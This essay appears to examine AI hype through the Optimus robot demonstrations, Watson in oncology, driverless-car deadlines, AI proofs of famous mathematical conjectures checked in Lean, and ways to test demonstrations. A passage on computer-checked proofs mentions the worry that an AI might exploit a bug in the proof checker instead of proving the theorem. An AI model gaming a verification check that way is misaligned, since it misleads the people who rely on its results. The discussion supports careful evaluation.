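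Some guests at Tesla's event worked out that humans were assisting the Optimus robots, and one robot bartender acknowledged that a human was assisting it. In his webcast remarks, Musk said that Optimus could babysit children and mow the lawn, but he didn't mention the assistance. Gene Munster, an investor who attended, said he had been "fooled". Several days later, an Optimus engineer, Milan Kovac, wrote that "of course they were human assisted to some extent". Tesla then released a video of a robot that it said was exploring a building autonomously, according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024).

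A remotely controlled robot can still demonstrate physical ability, since its hands, joints and balance have to be good enough to pour a drink. One analyst therefore read the event as a display of agility. But Musk was promoting a robot that would do chores on its own, which depends on software at least as much as on hands.

Tesla's later claims have been more specific. When a video of Optimus practising martial arts appeared in October 2025, Musk said that its movements were "AI, not tele-operated" (Fortune, 2025). But Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoid robots since 1992, says in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that companies across the industry publish videos of robots handling objects autonomously, while people operate the robots remotely at all the in-person demonstrations. Companies can also leave failed attempts out of the videos they publish.

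### From one result to a general claim

Sometimes a demonstration is genuine, but people conclude too much from it. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television in 2011, without staging or hidden help. IBM then promoted Watson as a tool that would transform medicine, especially cancer care.

Answering quiz questions has less in common with choosing cancer treatments than it seems. A quiz question has a short answer that somebody has already written down. An oncologist has to read an untidy medical record and choose among treatments when the evidence is incomplete, and may not find out for years whether the choice was right.

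The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began working with IBM in 2012 on a Watson system to advise doctors. By the time University of Texas auditors reviewed the project in 2016, it had cost about $62 million, and doctors had not used the system to treat patients. The auditors criticised how the center had managed and paid for the work, but said they were not judging the technology. IBM called the project a success and said MD Anderson could probably have put the system into use.

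A separate product, Watson for Oncology, did reach hospitals. In 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the medical news site STAT reported that, according to internal IBM documents, specialists had found unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York had trained the product on invented patients, whose number ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. IBM replied that it had kept improving the software in response to feedback and new evidence. The known examples of unsafe advice concerned hypothetical patients, so they don't show that Watson harmed anyone.

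In a study of 638 breast cancer patients in India, Watson agreed with a panel of specialists 93 percent of the time. The researchers defined agreement leniently, counting any case where Watson listed the panel's choice as either recommended or worth considering. Agreement also doesn't measure whether patients did better. If Watson had matched the panel perfectly, it would have added nothing except perhaps speed, and in the roughly 45 cases where they differed, there was no way to tell from the study who was right. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

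In 2025, an OpenAI executive overstated a result on Paul Erdős's mathematical problems, and he soon withdrew the claim. Benchmark scores can also lead people to overstate what AI can do, especially when the questions have leaked into the training data.

### Promised dates for driverless cars

Between 2015 and 2020, car and technology companies repeatedly predicted when driverless cars would arrive. Brooks keeps a list of 20 such predictions by executives, collected in 2017. The deadlines for 18 of them had passed by the start of 2026, and by his count none of the 20 had come true, even late. His standard is strict, since he doesn't count a car as driverless if it can call on a remote human for help. But several of the best-known promises failed by any standard.

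| Company and year | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | None by 2021; Ford closed its driverless venture in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise carried the public from 2022; General Motors closed the service in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production | About 1,500 by May 2025 |
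| Tesla, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | First rides in 2025; about 1,300 vehicles by December 2026 |

By the end of 2020, the public could take a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat in a few suburbs of Phoenix. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had opened the service that October. This was a real achievement, but a small fraction of what driverless-car companies had promised.

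The position in late 2026 is very different. Waymo operates in 15 American cities and provided 15 million rides in 2025 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In September 2026 it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone, about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

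Waymo hasn't shown that it can operate at a profit. Its cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though that division also includes other businesses.

Waymo's cars still need people, too. Brooks says remote workers are thought to help robotaxis every few miles, but the companies don't publish the figure. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 revealed some of this reliance. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. The cars could evidently handle most of them, but sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe. When too many requests came in at once, the service could not cope and stationary cars blocked streets.

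Tesla is further behind than Waymo. In December 2026, it announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Waymo had already passed 200 million by then (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Tesla didn't say whether its figure included miles with a safety supervisor on board. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026. The next day, the US road safety regulator said it was evaluating the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*).

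A promised technology can therefore work eventually, even if it misses its date. In 2021, someone who had watched the deadlines for driverless taxis pass might have concluded that they would never work. That conclusion would have been as wrong as believing the deadlines. A missed date is good evidence that a company's next date is unreliable, but weaker evidence that the technology is impossible.

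This reasoning can excuse any failure, though, because "eventually" sets no deadline. The number of paid rides with nobody in the front seats was a better guide than the promises. In the early 2020s, that number was rising at Waymo and stayed at zero at Tesla.

The promises have also changed. Brooks points out that "self-driving" used to mean a family car that would take its owner anywhere, and now usually means a taxi that works within a mapped area and can get help from a remote worker. Many passengers won't care about the difference, but anyone who says the 2017 forecasts have come true is using a weaker definition than the forecasters did.

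### Brooks's own score

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight. For most, he gave a "no earlier than" year, and for some he also gave a latest year. He has scored them publicly every year since.

Most of his dates have held up, though many people thought they were gloomy. He said driverless taxis would not reach ten major American cities before 2025, and Waymo ended 2025 in five. He also expected the "next big thing" in AI to emerge between 2023 and 2027, from a research paper somebody had already written. Large language models fit that description, although he says he had no idea it would be them.

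His clearest miss was his prediction that, before 2032, no driverless taxi would pick up and drop off passengers anywhere they liked, even within one part of a major city. By his own account, Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like that in 2024. He doesn't quite concede the point, because Waymo uses remote workers and its cars don't always stop where he wants. He has created a category called "hemming and hawing" for such cases.

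Brooks was wrong again in 2026, when he underestimated driverless taxis. In January he wrote that Tesla was years away from any realistic use of taxis without steering wheels, but eight months later the Cybercab was carrying passengers on a small scale. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities during the year, and it had reached 15 by October. Even so, Waymo would have to more than triple that number in 2027 to disprove his prediction that 50 of the largest cities won't have services like these before 2028. He has already scored that prediction as correct in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks).

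Brooks's record is less impressive than a count of his correct predictions suggests, because a "no earlier than" prediction is hard to get wrong. If he says that something won't happen before 2028 and it never happens, he is still right. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not make up 30 percent of American car sales before 2027. The share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent, so the prediction is safe, but he admits he was far too optimistic. He took more of a risk when he gave a latest date, as in his prediction that tourists would be taking suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, which has not happened.

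Despite these weaknesses, his scorecard is more useful than most forecasts. He kept the original wording and dates, so readers can see when he changes his standards and disagree with him. The 20 executives' predictions also had dates, but Brooks was the one who kept checking them.

### Who gains from overstatement

Companies have reasons to announce early and promise a lot, because investors pay for expected profits and a convincing demonstration can bring in money long before a product does. Guests at Tesla's October 2024 event included investors and Wall Street analysts, one of whom wrote to clients that the Optimus robot "stole the show". Musk's pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a target of a million operating robotaxis. Waymo, which already had a working service, raised $16 billion in February 2026 and said it was "no longer proving a concept".

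Promises can sell existing products too. Brooks says many people paid for Tesla's self-driving software because they expected their own cars to earn money as taxis. Demonstrations also attract staff. Musk said the sole goal of Tesla's AI Day in 2021 was to persuade talented people to join the company. He announced Optimus at that event, with a dancer in a robot costume.

A company can attract attention with a promise immediately, and it may be years before anyone can show that the promise has failed. Overstatement doesn't always help the company, though. Tesla's shares had their worst day in more than two months after its October 2024 event, apparently because investors wanted more detail about the robotaxi business.

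The best measurements of how exaggeration spreads come from health research rather than AI. In a 2014 study in the medical journal *BMJ*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the scientific papers they described and with 668 related news stories. They checked whether the press releases and news stories went beyond the papers in three ways.

| Exaggeration | In press releases | In news, if the press release exaggerated | In news, if it did not |
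|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claims about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from research on animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was already in universities' press releases about their own research, though journalists often get the blame for hype. Journalists also added some, as the last column shows. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggerated news. Press officers and journalists may have exaggerated some findings for the same reasons. Sumner and colleagues also measured exaggeration against the papers, which can themselves contain overstated results.

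They found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage than careful ones. If the same is true of AI, press offices that exaggerate are giving up accuracy and may not be getting more coverage for it. But AI companies may be more tempted to exaggerate than universities are, because a press release can also affect their share price.

### Earlier cycles of promise and retreat

AI researchers made confident promises long before they answered to shareholders. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. They had some grounds for confidence, since their program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia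 Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics.

Deep Blue's victory in 1997 came 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Computers have since proved important theorems and written music that many listeners can't distinguish from human work. Simon and Newell were right about the direction of three of their four predictions, but anyone who had planned a career or a budget around their dates would have been badly wrong.

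People overestimated early AI programs partly because the programs succeeded on small problems. Many of them searched through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. If a chess player has 30 possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means considering 810,000 sequences, and looking eight ahead means considering about 656 billion. A program that worked well on a small puzzle could therefore be useless on a slightly larger one.

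The mathematician James Lighthill made this "combinatorial explosion" central to a report for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. He saw some value in work on industrial automation and on modelling the brain, but thought the attempt to connect the two by building general-purpose robots had been disappointing. John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, objected that Lighthill had left out the field's main subject, the study of intelligence and problem-solving in general. Britain cut its support for AI research anyway. American funding also shrank in the 1970s. Commercial expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, later boomed, but funding fell again in the late 1980s. People call these periods of reduced funding AI winters.

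Research continued through the first AI winter. In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima described a network that could recognize a shape wherever it appeared in an image. Between about 1970 and 1982, several researchers worked out backpropagation, the method for training networks by passing errors backwards through their layers. Both became essential parts of modern AI, but someone judging progress by funding and enthusiasm would have missed them.

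The consulting firm Gartner turned this history into a general model, the hype cycle, in 1995. In this model, expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb gradually to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. The model is popular partly because it fits some memorable cases, such as the internet companies that collapsed in 2000.

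Gartner's hype cycle does much worse when people check it against a longer list of technologies. In 2016, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the charts Gartner had published since 2000, which covered more than 200 technologies. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had followed the predicted cycle even roughly, and more than 50 had appeared for just one year. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement to disappointment to widespread use, and that about six in ten of those that reached the disappointment stage never recovered.

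Neither check is precise, because Gartner often renamed or merged technologies, and researchers have to decide what counts as a peak or a recovery. But both suggest that disappointment doesn't reliably lead to success. In 2022 Ford closed its driverless-car venture while Waymo was expanding, and an investor couldn't have used the hype cycle to predict which company's cars would be carrying passengers four years later.

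## Mathematics from 2024 to 2026: from a withdrawn claim to proofs of famous conjectures

Driverless taxis came years after the dates companies had promised, but in mathematics a false claim about AI came true in less than three months. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that a model had solved ten problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, when it had only found solutions already published. In January 2026, AI solved a problem from the same collection, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

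### From puzzles to olympiad medals

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, was an early sign that language models could contribute to research. The model wrote short programs, another program ran and scored them, and the best ones went back into the prompt as examples for the next attempt. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. The method worked only on problems where a computer could score each attempt.

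Google DeepMind's next systems attempted problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In January 2024, AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program and about 26 for an average gold medallist. Its language model suggested extra points and lines to draw, and its rule-based program worked out what followed from them.

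That July, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry scored 28 out of 42 on the year's olympiad problems, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. But people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the system worked on some of them for up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours for the whole exam.

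In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for the gold that forecasters in 2022 had thought so unlikely. The score had risen by only seven points, but the conditions had changed much more, since the new models read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. Google DeepMind also reported that, on more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75 percent of the time and improved on it about 20 percent of the time.

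### The Erdős claim of October 2025

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems, many of which are still open. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, tracks them on a website.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim grew. A first post about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems was fairly modest. The mathematician Mark Sellke followed it by saying that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

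Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found papers, unknown to him, that solved the problems. On his site, "open" meant only that he personally knew of no solution, according to The Decoder. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted the mistake.

GPT-5's search was still useful because it found papers that Bloom, who keeps the list, had missed. Sellke's wording was accurate, but Weil mistakenly changed "listed as open" to "unsolved". Anyone at OpenAI could have caught the error by asking Bloom.

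The first real solutions came soon afterwards. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, proved one of the Erdős problems as the website stated it, but that version was easier than the one Erdős had intended. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, used GPT-5.2 and Aristotle to solve problem 728. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, judged that AI had solved it more or less autonomously after some feedback on a first attempt. Nobody found an earlier solution, but people found similar results with similar proofs.

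### The run of 2026

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Result | Found by | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture | False | OpenAI model | Nine outside mathematicians |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture | False in three or more dimensions | Levent Alpöge with Claude Fable 5 | Direct calculation |
| September | Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force | Solutions can break down | OpenAI model | Lean |
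| 6 October | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Proved | OpenAI model | Lean |
| October | Exponential Time Hypothesis | False | OpenAI and Anthropic models, separately | Lean |
| October | Local smoothing conjecture | Proved | OpenAI model | Lean |
| October | Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | Proved | OpenAI model | Lean and five outside experts |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Proved | Levent Alpöge with Claude | Lean and several independent checkers |

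The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that Bloom, who had corrected Weil seven months earlier, was among the mathematicians who published remarks in support.

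The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials. It says that if such a function's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another set of polynomials can undo the function. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a counterexample in three dimensions. Checking it means multiplying out the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the check takes very little time, and that nobody was likely to have found the example by brute force.

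The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's model proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, if a smooth outside force acts on it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, puts the computing cost at $15 million or more. The proof built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also been working on the problem, and Buckmaster's account of the pair's role differs substantially from OpenAI's. In November the pair announced a stronger result, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

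On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. By the company's account, summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), an unreleased model produced almost all the results, each with one agent and one prompt. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She complained, in messages published in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), that the paper was impossible to read without AI help.

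Three more results followed that month. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing *n* true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions with three values in each. There are 2ⁿ combinations, and the hypothesis was that no method could solve every case in time whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. OpenAI and Anthropic both found methods that do. Anthropic said its model had found the core of the algorithm with no human input. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. P versus NP, the question of whether 3-SAT can be solved much faster still, remains open.

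The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, limits how sharply waves can focus. It implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional case until 2025. The Yang–Mills result shows that the theory behind the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined, which is half of another famous problem. The experts who examined the proof accepted it but said that it didn't properly credit the earlier human work it relied on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

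### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number *x*, roughly one number in ln *x* is prime, and adding up these odds predicts how many primes there are up to *x*. How far the prediction can be off depends on a formula called the zeta function, and in particular on its zeros, the inputs for which it equals zero. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. If the largest real part is *θ*, then, leaving out smaller factors,

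*error in the predicted number of primes ≤ about x^θ*

The Riemann hypothesis is that every one of these zeros has a real part of exactly 1/2, which would make the error about the square root of *x*. Nobody had proved any *θ* below 1 until the quasi-Riemann result lowered it to 7/8 in October. There are about 10³⁸ primes below *x* = 10⁴⁰. The October result limits the error at that *x* to roughly 10³⁵, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10²⁰.

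Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of his account. They started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a different kind of number system. The argument uses multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function touches zero at one point, which has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge had a simplified case where two ideas could replace multiplicity, and he guided the work towards the right general setting. Claude then suggested chaining about √X copies of an operation called a theta lift, each of which would take the place of one touch. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

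Alpöge's timeline begins with a related announcement by OpenAI on 6 October, so the proof drew on a rival company's AI as well as on human work. He also had a part in the Jacobian counterexample and the second Navier–Stokes result. His repeated involvement is some evidence that the person using the model still mattered, although OpenAI's use of single prompts suggests that many problems needed much less guidance.

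### What a computer check establishes

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which no person has read. Mathematicians still accepted it within about a day, because Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules of logic.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, lists what else people have to check: that the Lean statement means what the mathematicians meant, that the code runs, that it proves that statement and not another, and that the proof is valid.

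Buzzard gives an example of a theorem stated wrongly in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the theorem is false if written for all natural numbers, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the false statement but no proof of it. A wrong statement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because Lean can certify a proof of the wrong thing. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

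The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to settle because experts had already written and vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

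Several checkers are better than one because Lean's kernel has had bugs, some of which allowed proofs that 0 = 1. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another. Two checkers used on the Riemann proof, including one Breitner wrote, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, but Breitner had never seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to.

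The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had failed. Three of OpenAI's October papers, none with Lean code, were withdrawn because of a sign error.

A checked proof is unusually lasting evidence because it is valid no matter how many failed attempts came before it. It also remains valid if the company withdraws the model or nobody can get the same result again. A mathematician needs only one valid proof, whereas a customer who saw OpenAI's best of 512 DALL-E pictures still had to know how often the next one would be good.

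People can also improve a proof once they have it. A group led by Luke Sernau has rewritten the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly report on mathematics and AI, describes a race to simplify an October proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, which nobody had been able to rule out, do not exist. Ben Green of Oxford produced a much more elegant version in conversation with OpenAI's model Astra, and Barreto got a version down to three pages.

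Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. After the Riemann proof, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett (2026), *After the heroes*).

### How often, at what cost, and on which problems

A proof shows that a theorem is true, but not how reliably the model can prove others. In a lecture in the summer of 2026, Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom list his other objections in *FrontierMath Erdős*: companies often don't disclose what an attempt cost, how much people helped, or how much of the answer was already in the literature. The October 2025 episode is an extreme example of the last of these.

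OpenAI gave more information than usual about its October release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the 372 results amount to 9.3 percent. OpenAI said that 63 percent of these results were full solutions, which puts the rate of full solutions at about 6 percent. An earlier announcement gave a rate of 45 percent, presumably on a different list of problems.

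Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, the cost of a full solution was

*4,000 × ($100 to $1,000) ÷ 234 ≈ $1,700 to $17,000*

Even the higher figure is about a thousandth of what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes. The average also leaves out the hardest work, because the quasi-Riemann proof, according to OpenAI, did not come from its standard procedure.

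*FrontierMath Erdős* measures success under fixed conditions. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, for their interest and difficulty. A model works alone, with a budget of $300 per problem, and must produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3 percent), and the four other AIs tested solved none. With so few problems, Astra's result is consistent with a true success rate of about 0.4 to 10 percent, so it doesn't conflict with OpenAI's 6 percent.

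AI's success on some problems may also be weak evidence that it can solve others. As late as August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described answers to Erdős problems as AI's greatest mathematical successes, and asked what made those problems different. The Riemann hypothesis result is stronger evidence of general ability because people had named that problem in advance as the test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that the famous problems AI had solved before then might have been ones that happened to suit it.

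### Was it a jump?

Most forecasters and many mathematicians were surprised. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one around 2035, though Mowshowitz cautions that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date. The mathematician Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction". Even after that result, the full proof was a huge surprise, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). In an introduction to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Buzzard says that in 2024 he wouldn't have believed a description of 2026.

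Others had already changed their minds about AI. In September, Aaronson admitted that he had been wrong, and criticised people who respond to each new result by asking for a harder one. The night before the Riemann announcement, someone at dinner asked him whether a proof was still several years away, and he said they shouldn't be sure that it was. One reader of his blog had bet that a proof would come by the end of 2027. Tao had said a month earlier that mathematics was entering "an industrial era".

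The mathematical advance was abrupt. The best proven value of *θ* had stayed at 1 since before 1900, then fell to 7/8 in October and 1/2 in November. The formula for the size of a jump divides by the earlier rate of progress, which was zero here, so it cannot express this jump as a finite number of years.

AI itself may have improved less abruptly than these results suggest. A proof fails if it has even one gap that can't be repaired, so, as with a threshold score, a small gain in the reliability of each step can bring many long proofs within reach at once. Companies also tried much harder in 2026. As far as anyone has disclosed, nobody had used $15 million of computing on a single theorem before, or given one model 4,000 open problems.

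Some of the abilities needed for the Riemann proof had already been demonstrated. In September, an Anthropic model had translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, a task Buzzard was also working on (Xena's *FLT* (2026)). The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof were not a large increase in scale, so the new part was finding the argument.

The public saw fewer of these steps. The economist Joshua Gans checked the front page of the *New York Times* the day after OpenAI's 722 papers came out and found nothing about them (Gans (2026), *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths*). The Riemann proof was widely covered, and Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember it as the moment AI overtook human mathematicians. Someone who had last heard about AI and mathematics when Weil withdrew his claim would have learned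 of thirteen months of progress in a day. But researchers also had little time to adjust, because only ten months passed between the first Erdős solution and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

It is harder to tell whether the models themselves jumped. The best public models improved steadily on Epoch AI's index of general capability up to June 2026, but the index doesn't cover the unreleased models that made many of the discoveries that followed. *FrontierMath Erdős* tests every model on the same problems with the same budget, so its scores could eventually show a trend, but so far there are only five, and four of them are zero.

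## How to test whether a demonstration holds up beyond the examples shown

The benchmark of open Erdős problems fixes the problems, the budget and the standard of proof before any model starts. Most demonstrations don't set such conditions, so viewers have to ask for them and then run the tests that the company left out. Each test detects a different fault, so a system can pass one and fail the next.

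### State the claim

Nobody can test the claim that an AI agent "handles refunds", because no result would contradict it. Anyone with a particular shop's refund requests could test a more specific claim, such as that the agent correctly settles 90 percent of the requests from November on its first attempt, without human help and for less than $1 each.

Writing the claim out this way often exposes its weaknesses before any testing starts. If a company won't say how many attempts it made or how much people helped, it may be showing the best of hundreds of attempts or the skill of its operators. An agent that needs $300 of computing is too expensive to use for a $20 refund. How an agent fails also matters. If two agents each settle 90 percent of requests, but one passes the rest to an employee and the other refunds the wrong customers, only the first is safe to leave running overnight.

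Companies often publish scores without saying much about the prompts, tools and number of tries behind them. In one week of September 2026, four companies released major models. Going by the published benchmarks alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better at programming than GPT-6 and far better than Claude Fable 5.1. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, doubted this ranking because companies had revealed so little about how they got their scores. Scores obtained with different tools may not be comparable.

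Even a precise claim can mislead if the test is faulty. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) lists how average pass rates changed after Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired some tasks. The rate rose from 5 to 80 percent on one programming task and fell from 53 to 37 percent on another, because the broken version of the second task had accepted wrong answers.

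SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair that featured in several forecasts, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop using it. OpenAI had examined the 27.6 percent of tasks that models most often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The company suggested SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken too. Somebody should read a sample of the tasks and the failures before trusting a score.

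### Repeat it

Repeating a task shows how much of a success was luck. Researchers use two measures with similar names. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, which is relevant when a developer picks the best of many songs. Pass^k is the chance of success in all *k* tries, which is relevant when a model has to get every step of an answer right. If the tries are independent and each has probability *p* of success, pass@k equals *1 − (1 − p)ᵏ* and pass^k equals *pᵏ*.

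| Success on one try | At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Success in all eight (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, but has only a 43 percent chance of succeeding in all eight. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, is enough for a proof that a computer can check. When each failure costs money, as with refunds, pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed, is more informative.

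People do confuse pass@k with pass^k. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites results from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, on which GPT-4o completed 61 percent of retail tasks on one try but only 25 percent in all eight tries. The paper labels the lower figure pass@8, but the correct label is pass^8.

These results also show why testers can't reliably calculate pass^k from an average success rate. Raising GPT-4o's 61 percent average to the eighth power gives only 2 percent, but it achieved 25 percent. The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard, but GPT-4o evidently succeeded almost every time on some tasks and seldom on others. To find pass^k for a varied set of tasks, testers have to repeat each task and count the ones on which the model succeeds every time.

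Even a perfect record leaves room for failures. If a system fails at a rate *f*, its chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out a failure rate only if it would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *f*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives a convenient approximation called the rule of three:

*highest failure rate still plausible ≈ 3 ÷ number of successes without a failure*

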